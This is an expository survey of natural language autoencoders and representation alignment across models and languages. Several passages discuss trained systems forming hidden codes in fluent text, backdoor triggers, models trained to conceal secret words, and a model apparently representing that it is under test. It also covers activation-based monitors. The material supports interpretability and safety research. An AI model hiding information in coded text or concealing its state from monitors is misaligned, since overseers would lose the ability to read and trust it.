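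The wording of a question can also suggest its answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewordings of the questions shifted the scores by up to 10 percent. Their main method uses no questions and needs no known answers.

### The natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into text and the text back into an activation. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study, which itself stays fixed. One is the describer (the paper's term is activation verbalizer), and the other is the reconstructor. A training step works as follows:

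1. Take an activation $h$ from one chosen layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply it by a constant and put it in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The describer writes a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give $z$ to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the chosen one. Its activation at the last token, after a learned linear map and offset, is the reconstruction $\hat{h}$.
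4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$.
5. Reward the describer with $-\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$.

The describer needs reinforcement learning because it picks discrete words, and backpropagation can't carry the error through that choice. In the versions for open models, the describer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

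The describer was not previously trained to take a late-layer activation in place of a token embedding, so at first it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features of each text that mattered most for predicting what came next. They trained the describer to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. During later reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the describer's word choices close to those it learned in the warm start.

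They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), as with sparse autoencoders, except that the reconstruction comes from a text. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. An FVE of 0.75 means the typical error is half the activations' typical distance from their average, so it corresponds roughly to $r = 0.5$ in the volume bound.

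FVE is more informative than the cosine between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ because it accounts for the component that the activations share. If two random activations have a cosine of 0.6, as words did in the middle layers of GPT-2, then for vectors of length 1 the average squared distance from the mean is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. A reconstructor that returned the average direction for every description would still reach an average cosine of $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$. An FVE of 0.7 corresponds to a squared error of $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, or a cosine of about 0.94.

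### Testing for hidden codes

The reward does not require the text to be readable or to mean what it appears to mean. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while FVE rose. A describer and a reconstructor trained together could also develop a private code within fluent English, for instance by using paragraph order as a signal.

To look for codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the finished descriptions and measured how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French caused only small drops, and the drops didn't grow over training. Summarising a description in two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, but a summary also removes ordinary content.

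These tests work well for codes based on order, punctuation or exact phrasing, but they could miss a code in which a word stands for the wrong thing. If the pair used "mirror" whenever the text mentioned a lamp, a French translation would say "miroir", so the reconstructor might still produce the activation for a lamp.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in a small artificial setting. The texts came from templates with slots for particular facts, so the true content was always known. In all five runs of standard training, the describer filled some slots with false words that the reconstruction depended on. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that describer, the rate at which the reconstruction depended on the coded slots fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while the true claims kept their effect.

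Swapping in an outside reconstructor is a better test for private codes than paraphrasing, and its results on real autoencoders are mixed. In Denamganaï's experiments, an outside reconstructor did as well as the original with the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Gemma-3-12B the original had some advantage. Private codes are therefore a real possibility, though they don't seem to explain most of these autoencoders' performance.

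### The missing 20 to 40 percent

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means that 20 to 40 percent of the variation in activations is lost when they are reconstructed from text. Words may still be able to express what was lost.

Strictly speaking, however, any vector can be expressed as text by writing out its coordinates in digits. Any activation that a model computes from a text also has an exact description in words, because running the model on the same text again produces the same activation. Even a small part of the text is enough to reconstruct much of the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that described activations from 12 consecutive positions.

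A readable description could perhaps convey much of the missing part without copying the input, because much of the gap seems to come from limited training and short descriptions. FVE roughly doubled between the warm start and the end of training, although the vocabulary stayed the same. It grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. The descriptions are also at most about 500 tokens long.

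The reconstructor may also cause errors, because it can fail to turn a fact in the description into the right vector. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. The three had different amounts of training, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it shows that descriptions can be more informative even when FVE is lower.

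Descriptions can also miss content that is known and easy to put into words, such as a digit. Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a very similar system, developed independently for Qwen3-8B. Chalnev gave the model expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and had the system describe the activation at the end. The descriptions mostly contained common numbers such as 5, 10 or 12, whatever the answer was. But a linear probe on the same activations found the first digit of the answer every time for problems of medium difficulty.

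Chalnev's descriptions also failed at first to identify the language of a text, with 51 to 55 percent correct on a yes-or-no question. Accuracy rose to between 79 and 86 percent once the training data included other languages, so the first result didn't show that the method couldn't describe a text's language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", though they call this concern speculative. For example, a model with an implanted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They are uncertain whether their autoencoders would reveal such a trigger, but say that unverbalizable information hasn't been an obstacle in their work so far.

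Unverbalizable information differs from what they call unverbalized information, which a model represents but doesn't mention in its output. The secret word in the hint-giving model is unverbalized, but it can obviously be put into words.

The missing 20 to 40 percent is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on the share that readable text can't convey than as an estimate of that share. The limit holds only if the recovered part doesn't depend on hidden codes. Share of variance is also a poor measure of importance, since 6 to 7 percent of the variance was enough to change a model's answer in the J-lens experiments.

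### False details

Descriptions also contain many false statements about the original text. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, the rate of such statements stayed roughly flat while FVE rose. For example, a text about Korean historical records was described as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention.

As in this example, most false claims were at least related to the topic. Claims were true more often when they were about general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, therefore recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings in other ways.

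Dingeto's audit of a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B helps explain why false details survive. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and the reconstruction got worse for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. This figure is a lower bound, because when a topic was known to be present, a similar check detected it only 28 percent of the time. Still, the reward apparently has little effect on most details. The reconstruction collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depends on what the text is about.

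Most of the specific facts may not have been in the activation. Probes recovered them only about a third as well as they recovered the general topic. The describer had also learned from its warm start to use many examples and quotations. If an activation shows that a text is about a Korean dynasty but not which king it mentions, such a describer will probably name a king anyway, since a wrong name carries almost no penalty.

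In principle, the reconstructor could help filter out such claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims and found that, on average, deleting a true one hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The difference was too noisy to be used for judging individual claims.

### Identifying a vector and describing it truly

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the trouble goes beyond false details. A description can do two jobs. It can identify an activation, by picking it out from others, and it can characterise it, by stating what it does in the model. Their example is a description with two parts: the activation occurs at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The argument runs roughly as follows:

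1. The reward depends only on how close the reconstruction is to the activation.
2. The first part of the description may be enough to get close.
3. If so, one can delete the second part, or replace it with a false one of similar effect on the vector, without lowering the reward.
4. A high reward is therefore no evidence that the second part is true.

The fourth step follows whenever the third holds, and Dingeto's audit suggests that the third step often holds. A false characterisation generally changes the reconstruction, and the reward falls if the change moves it away from the activation. But because the penalty depends on distance, a false statement can be penalised less than a true one if its reconstruction is closer to the activation.

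Denamganaï proves a more general version. Suppose we consistently swap words, such as "cat" and "dog", in every description and have the reconstructor undo the swap first. Every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, so no reconstruction score can distinguish the new system from the original, even though its descriptions now give readers false information.

Chalnev's results show that a description can identify an activation without being accurate. For each of 1,000 activations, Chalnev generated a description, turned it back into a vector and looked for the nearest of the 1,000 originals, which was the correct one 95.7 percent of the time. But singling out one of 1,000 candidates takes only about ten yes-or-no facts, and none of them has to concern what the activation does. In one text, Alice gave apples to Bob, but a description of the activation said that Sarah gave away marbles.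 The description got the details wrong but could still be enough to distinguish the activation from the other 999. Chalnev concluded that the test mostly confirmed that the round trip worked, "not that the descriptions are good."

Denamganaï tested the distinction. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote a true account and several false versions that each changed one or two claims. Other models then tried to identify the true account using an autoencoder's description. The score is 0 percent if the description helps no more than one from an unrelated conversation, and 100 percent if it allows a perfect ranking.

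When the task was to find the right conversation, the scores for Qwen were between 58 and 74 percent. When the task was to distinguish the true account from its close rivals, a language model given the description scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. Given the conversation itself, it scored between 92 and 100 percent. At least for these two models, then, a description can identify the right conversation without being accurate about it.

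Descriptions seem to be more than guesses about the surrounding text, because they also work for vectors that no text produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took activations for words and computed sums such as king − man + woman. In four models, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions of these sums contained the expected word (here "queen"), and almost none contained the subtracted word. The rate was still 77 to 82 percent for sums where descriptions of the third word's activation alone had never contained the answer.

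They also described the differences in activations between ordinary models and versions trained to conceal a secret word. The descriptions revealed most of the secret words, and the most informative positions came before the user's message, when the model hadn't yet given any hints. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders trained only on the original models described the activations themselves. Across twelve models trained to conceal a word, these descriptions contained the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions.

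### Do the edit experiments answer the objection?

If a description accurately states what an activation does, changing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written any of the second line.

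The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and the edited version through the reconstructor, which gave two vectors, $\hat{h}_{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat{h}_{\text{edit}}$. They then changed the model's real activation to

$$h + \alpha \|h\| \, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \hat{h}_{\text{edit}} - \hat{h}_{\text{orig}},$$

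where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

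A second experiment avoids the possibility that the edit merely makes the word "mouse" more likely. The prompt asked for an odd number, but the system instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and added the resulting vector at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had a smaller effect. However, its preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the result apparently couldn't be replicated through the public version of the model.

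Šekrst and Geld accept these results but deny that they vindicate the reconstruction score. In their view, the edits show that a word picks out a state that influences the output. They don't show whether that state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since the same edit could work for any of them. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the evidence came from the model's behaviour, which is the kind of independent test they want.

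They seem right about the score. Their objection is weaker against the descriptions researchers have tested, because "the model is going to rhyme with rabbit" predicts what will happen after the edit, and that prediction came true about half the time.

But the experiment tests the reconstructor more than the describer. Any two sentences that differ in "rabbit" and "mouse" would produce a difference vector, even if a person made them up. The description of the couplet also mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the text, and changing it to a red coat would produce a vector too. A stricter test would compare edits of claims known to be true with edits of claims known to be false. If both changed the model's behaviour equally well, a successful edit wouldn't show that the original claim was true.

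Šekrst and Geld propose a similar check, in which a researcher edits the part of a description that states what an activation does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activation and compares the effect with what the claim predicts.

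Independent evidence has sometimes confirmed a description. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the text pointed to it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such data.

Descriptions of a model's beliefs are harder to confirm. According to some descriptions from safety tests, Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, even when its output never mentioned this. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any sampled token included this claim. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing tests, and more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. The rate fell or stayed level when they made the prompts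 more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the model represented only that the prompts looked artificial and had no belief about being tested. The evidence so far does not rule this out, but it does show that the model represents some difference between tests and ordinary use.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't report

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model contains but can't output when asked for it. They used three traits: the age group of blog writers, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of people who wrote essays in English. They removed texts that revealed the answer. They then asked Qwen3-8B about each trait in 32 wordings, once with the text and once with only descriptions of activations from four to eight places in it.

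For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B did better with the descriptions than with the text, even though the descriptions leave out most of what the text contains. This suggests that the model represents traits that help it predict the next word but doesn't use them when it answers a question. Some of the improvement may come from the describer, which is a language model with extra training and could infer a trait from other things in the activation. The result also doesn't extend to the strongest models, since Claude Opus 4.8 identified the traits from the text alone much better than Qwen3-8B did.

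Results on all the researchers' tests improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, but further training had mixed effects. The descriptions became better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, and worse at revealing the period of a book and the methods the model had used to solve math problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description with limited space gradually loses information that is useful to a reader but contributes little to the reconstruction.

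They say a description might also lack something because the activation doesn't contain it, or because the describer hasn't yet learned to report it. These reasons can be hard to tell apart. Their descriptions were not much help in determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and they suspect that the activations contain little information about this. In Denamganaï's experiments with hints, however, a linear probe found the information in the activations of two other models, even though the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

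Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims. They added 50 rounds at the end of training that rewarded the describer for true claims and penalized it for false ones. Another language model judged the claims by comparing each description with the text and several possible continuations. The share of checkable claims that were true rose substantially. The descriptions became less sensitive to added concepts, but the other tests showed no clear loss.

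Applying the same reward throughout training also made descriptions vaguer. For example, one text announced a Korean language programme's event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary description wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University in Chicago. The version trained with the reward throughout called it an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is correct but much less specific. A model can avoid false statements by being more accurate or less specific, and the second is apparently easier to learn. The reward also applies only to claims that can be checked against a text, so the judge gave no credit or penalty for statements about the model's inner state.

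Despite these problems, descriptions can be useful for finding out where to look. In one test, automated investigators had to discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, without access to its training data. Anthropic reports that they succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without one. But the method takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical.

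Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for such tools is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on methods that turn activations into text. In December 2026, Lindsey judged these methods promising but still too unreliable to serve as the main safeguard.

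## Matching two spaces by the relations among their points

Two separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, and their vectors may differ in number of dimensions, so the distance from a vector in one model to a vector in the other is meaningless. Distances within one model can still be compared with distances within the other. Two spaces match in this relational sense if their points can be paired so that the distance between any two points in one space agrees with the distance between their partners in the other.

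For example, suppose two models store three words in two dimensions, and the second space is the first one turned by 90 degrees:

| Word | First space | Second space | Nearest word in the first space |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | river |
| river | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) | train |
| train | (−2, −3) | (3, −2) | dog |

Looking up the nearest word gives the wrong answer for all three. But the distances between the words are the same in both spaces: "dog" is 4.47 from "river" and 5.83 from "train", and "river" is 5.10 from "train". Rotating the second space back by 90 degrees puts every word on its counterpart.

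### Finding the best rotation

Real spaces never agree exactly, so one looks for the rotation that leaves the smallest error. Suppose we know $n$ pairs of points that belong together. Let the columns of $X$ be their vectors in one space and the columns of $Y$ their vectors in the other, with $d$ dimensions each. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \|WX - Y\|_F^2,$$

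where the subscript $F$ means that we add up the squared errors over all entries. The condition $W^\top W = I$ allows only rotations and mirror images, which leave all distances unchanged.

The problem has an exact solution. Expanding the square gives $\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(WXY^\top)$, and only the last term depends on $W$. If $YX^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, that trace equals $\sum_i \sigma_i Z_{ii}$ with $Z = U^\top W V$. $Z$ is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity matrix. Hence

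$$W^* = UV^\top.$$

In the example, this formula returns the 90-degree rotation with no error. In 300 dimensions, 300 pairs with linearly independent vectors would be enough if the spaces matched perfectly, but the spaces don't, so researchers use thousands of pairs.

### From one human language to another

The method comes from machine translation. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, noticed that the vectors for numbers and animals form similar patterns in English and Spanish. They fitted a linear map (not restricted to rotations) to the 5,000 most frequent English words and their Spanish translations, then tested it on the next 1,000. With vectors trained on billions of words of news, the nearest Spanish word was the listed translation 53 percent of the time, with synonyms counted as errors.

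They also tried accepting a translation only if its cosine was at least 0.6. They then translated 54 percent of the test words and got 71 percent of those right. With a threshold of 0.7, coverage fell to 17 percent and accuracy rose to 78 percent.

Conneau and colleagues removed the need for a dictionary. They trained a classifier to distinguish rotated English vectors from Spanish ones, and adjusted the rotation until the classifier did badly. They then took frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours as provisional translations and solved the Procrustes problem for those pairs. From English to Spanish, the method was right 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.4 percent for a rotation fitted to a 5,000-word dictionary. It was less accurate than the dictionary-based rotation for Russian (44.0 percent compared with 51.7) and Chinese (32.5 percent compared with 42.7).

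The method broke down for other languages. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, compared it with a simple alternative that starts from words spelled identically in both languages:

| Languages | No dictionary | Starting from identical words |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
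| English–Greek | 0.07% | 43.0% |
| English–Finnish | 0.09% | 28.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.00% | 31.5% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

A much larger Finnish text collection didn't help, partly because the patterns differ between languages. Søgaard and colleagues drew ten random samples of frequent English nouns and linked each noun to its nearest neighbours. The Spanish translations formed the same network in only one of the ten samples. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) found that the best linear map also changes from one neighbourhood of the space to another.

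But the scores near zero mostly reflect a failed search, and the spaces may still correspond. Starting from identical words, the researchers found a usable rotation for all three languages, and about one in ten runs without a dictionary did as well on them as on Turkish. *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018) reports an even clearer case, in which two algorithms produced English vectors from the same texts. A linear map fitted with known pairs aligned the vectors perfectly, but the dictionary-free method failed to find such a map. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020), Li, Luo and colleagues improved the search and reached 14 to 56 percent between English and Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai.

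Human vocabularies also align better on some subjects than on others. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared the neighbourhoods of 1,010 meanings across 41 languages. Words for numbers, quantities and kinship aligned best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts aligned much less well. Two languages aligned better when their speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures. There is therefore no single human arrangement of concepts for a model to match, so a model could fit English well and another language badly.

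### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data or purpose. In the idealised version of their argument, there are four premises:

1. Pictures and texts are observations of the same underlying events.
2. Each kind of observation is one-to-one, so different events always give different pictures and different texts.
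3. A model learns vectors whose inner products reflect how often two observations occur close together, compared with chance.
4. Larger models trained on more tasks come closer to this ideal.

The third premise has an exact form. For observations $a$ and $b$, the model learns

$$f(a)^\top f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1 percent of moments and together in 0.5 percent, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9. By the second premise, the probabilities are the same whether we observe the events in pictures or in words, so both models learn the same inner products up to a constant. The constant cancels when we compute distances, so all distances agree and one rotation or mirror image (plus a shift) turns one space into the other.

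Huh and colleagues give three reasons for the fourth premise. The more tasks a representation has to work for, the fewer representations there are that will do, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

The second premise is the weakest. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not convey what a total solar eclipse is like. They suggest that models trained on two kinds of data may converge only as far as the data share information. The proof of the third premise covers only certain contrastive models, which learn to distinguish pairs that occur together from random pairs, but most language models learn to predict the next token.

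To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counted how many pairs were on both lists. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more like one another. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a strong match obscured by noise or a poor match.

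### Translating between models without shared texts

If text models share one geometry, it should be possible to translate between them without any known pairs, as Conneau and colleagues did for languages. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, attempted this for models that turn a whole text into one vector. Their system, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different texts. It passes both kinds of vector through a shared space, and training imposes four requirements:

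- A classifier should not be able to distinguish translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector sent into the shared space and back should return unchanged.
- So should a vector translated into the other model's space and back.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors.

To test a translation, the researchers found which of 8,192 real vectors in the target space was nearest to it. Across 20 combinations of five models, the nearest vector came from the right text 82 to 100 percent of the time. The average cosine between a translation and the correct vector ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

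High cosines alone don't show that vec2vec matches texts correctly. Jha and colleagues compared it with optimal transport, a baseline that assigns each vector to a candidate in the other space. From the model Granite to the model GTE, optimal transport reached an average cosine of 0.85 but almost never chose the right text, while vec2vec reached 0.87 and chose the right text 95 percent of the time. The baseline's cosine is probably high because all vectors in a space share a component, so the percentage of correct texts is a more reliable measure.

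Six of the 20 combinations were also easy because the vectors, which came from models built on the same base network (BERT), matched at least 99 percent of the time without translation. In the other 14, untranslated vectors almost never matched, so vec2vec did find a correspondence there.

Its success depended on the texts and the models. On medical records, accuracy in those 14 combinations fell to between 1 and 60 percent. With the image-and-text model CLIP, it ranged from 0 to 72 percent. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. With 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, accuracy in one combination dropped from 92 to 1 percent.

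Jha and colleagues consider this compelling evidence for a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, limited to text models with the same training objective. It is good evidence that such models arrange ordinary English texts in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about models that learn from different kinds of data, where the original hypothesis is most surprising.

### Four tests of the convergence claim

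The strongest criticism is that similarity scores can make larger models seem more alike by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some scores rise with the number of dimensions even when two sets of vectors are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

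Gröger and colleagues' remedy resembles the percentile rule for nearest words. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recomputed the best score many times, and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. They applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. For CKA, a score that compares all pairwise similarities at once, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

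Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even shared neighbours reflect only coarse similarity. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest make up about 1 percent, and many count as neighbours only because nothing closer is available. When they searched among 15 million items, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more choice, a vision model might return a car in the same pose, while a language model returns a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35 to 62 percent of their neighbours in the larger collections.

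When the number of neighbours was kept at 1 percent of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language remained stable as the collection grew. Longer captions brought the two kinds of model closer, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Missing detail in the captions therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) say in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger's team compared local with global structure and neighbours with distances at the same time. To separate the two comparisons, You and Jang's team linked all the items into the shortest possible network, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models share. This global measure still rose with model size after the shuffling correction. Agreement weakened at both the local and global scales when they also required the linked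 items to be about equally far apart in both models.

Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) reconcile much of this in their reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*. They prove that the tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 percent of those shared by vision and language models, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour test. They also show that correcting the best score over layers can remove a real trend, because the chance level depends on the model. When they fixed the layer in advance, the corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model, so it is still unclear whether the overall geometry converges. They attribute at least part of the decline in the large collections to the finer scale of the test. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' result, since models of the same kind did much better on that finer test.

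None of these corrections shows that the similarity was learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks with similar designs are similar because they pass on much of the structure of their input. Shuffling the inputs would destroy this similarity too, so a shuffling test would still count it as real.

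On this evidence, vision and language models share broad categories but not fine distinctions. Matching their spaces by relations could probably identify the region for cars, but not the point for a particular make.

### Comparing models with people

Two models can match each other without matching people. Human concepts don't come with coordinates, so researchers collect similarity judgments from people, often by showing them three things and asking which is the odd one out. The THINGS database contains 4.7 million such judgments from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. That is less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets.

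*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes how to score a model on these data. The inner product of each pair of vectors measures how similar the two items are, and the model's choice is the item outside the most similar pair. If the values are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and train, and 0.2 for dog and train, the odd one out is the train. The score is the share of choices that match a person's, and random guessing would give one third.

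A perfect score is usually impossible because people disagree about many triplets. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which uses a similar task with words, therefore compares each model's choice with the majority's. A high score doesn't require equal distances. In the example, changing 0.8 to 0.31 wouldn't change the choice.

One of the largest comparisons, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), collected 35,000 triplet judgments from each of 77 language models on a sample of the THINGS concepts and compared the resulting arrangements with the human one. Models trained to follow instructions were among the most human-like, while the number of parameters made little difference. This result gives little reason to think that larger models, if they are converging, are converging on the human arrangement.

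Colour is a more favourable case. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that distances between colour words in language models closely resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. They got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in photographs. But colours vary in only a few ways, so we can't conclude much from this about concepts in general.

### When the relations fit more than one set of names

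Even a perfect relational match may not determine which point has which name. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle, and people arrange them in the same way. Rotating the circle by one step moves Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, but leaves every distance unchanged. There are seven such rotations, counting the one that leaves every day in place, and each has a mirror image, so 14 ways of naming the points fit the distances equally well, though only one is correct.

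In general, suppose that reordering the points by some permutation $\pi$ changes no distance:

$$D_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} = D_{ij} \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

Any score based only on distances is then the same for the correct names and for the names reordered by $\pi$, so neither more data of the same kind nor a better search can identify the correct names.

Real patterns are rarely so regular. If Saturday and Sunday are closer to each other than other neighbouring days, only two of the 14 namings remain: the correct one and its mirror image, which swaps Saturday with Sunday and Friday with Monday. The mirror image can be ruled out only if some other distance also differs by more than the measurement noise. This could be one reason dictionary-free methods sometimes converge on a wrong alignment, though nobody seems to have tested it.

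Using less of the pattern makes the ambiguity worse. Conneau and colleagues tried matching two languages using only the directions in which their word vectors vary and the amount of variation along each. This leaves the sign of each direction open, so in 300 dimensions there are $2^{300}$ possible alignments, or about $10^{90}$. They tried to resolve the signs, but the method failed, and they attributed the failure to ignoring the finer details of the pattern.

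Knowing a few names solves the problem. If we know which point is Monday, only the two directions around the circle remain, and a second name, such as Tuesday, tells us which is correct. This is why identically spelled words helped so much with Finnish and Greek. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical argument that alignment alone is not enough and that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what fixes a representation's content.

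The objection is therefore most serious for a space in which no point has a known name. It is less serious for a language model, because its token embeddings already come with tens of thousands of names. In $d$ dimensions, the distances to $d + 1$ known points in general position determine an unknown point's position, but there may be no human word at that position.

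## Concepts for which people have no word

If a model's vector lies where there is no human word, people could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that they will have to:

1. Machines form concepts that differ from people's.
2. Existing words don't name those concepts concisely.
3. To understand and control machines, people need concise names that they can combine with other words.
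4. People therefore need new words, or neologisms.

A neologism could convey a human concept to a model, or give people a word for a concept that the model already represents.

Hewitt and colleagues assume the first claim without arguing for it, and they expect that even concepts that seem shared would differ on close inspection. The best evidence they cite comes from chess, where programs play better than any person.

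### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Much of what it learned is familiar to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

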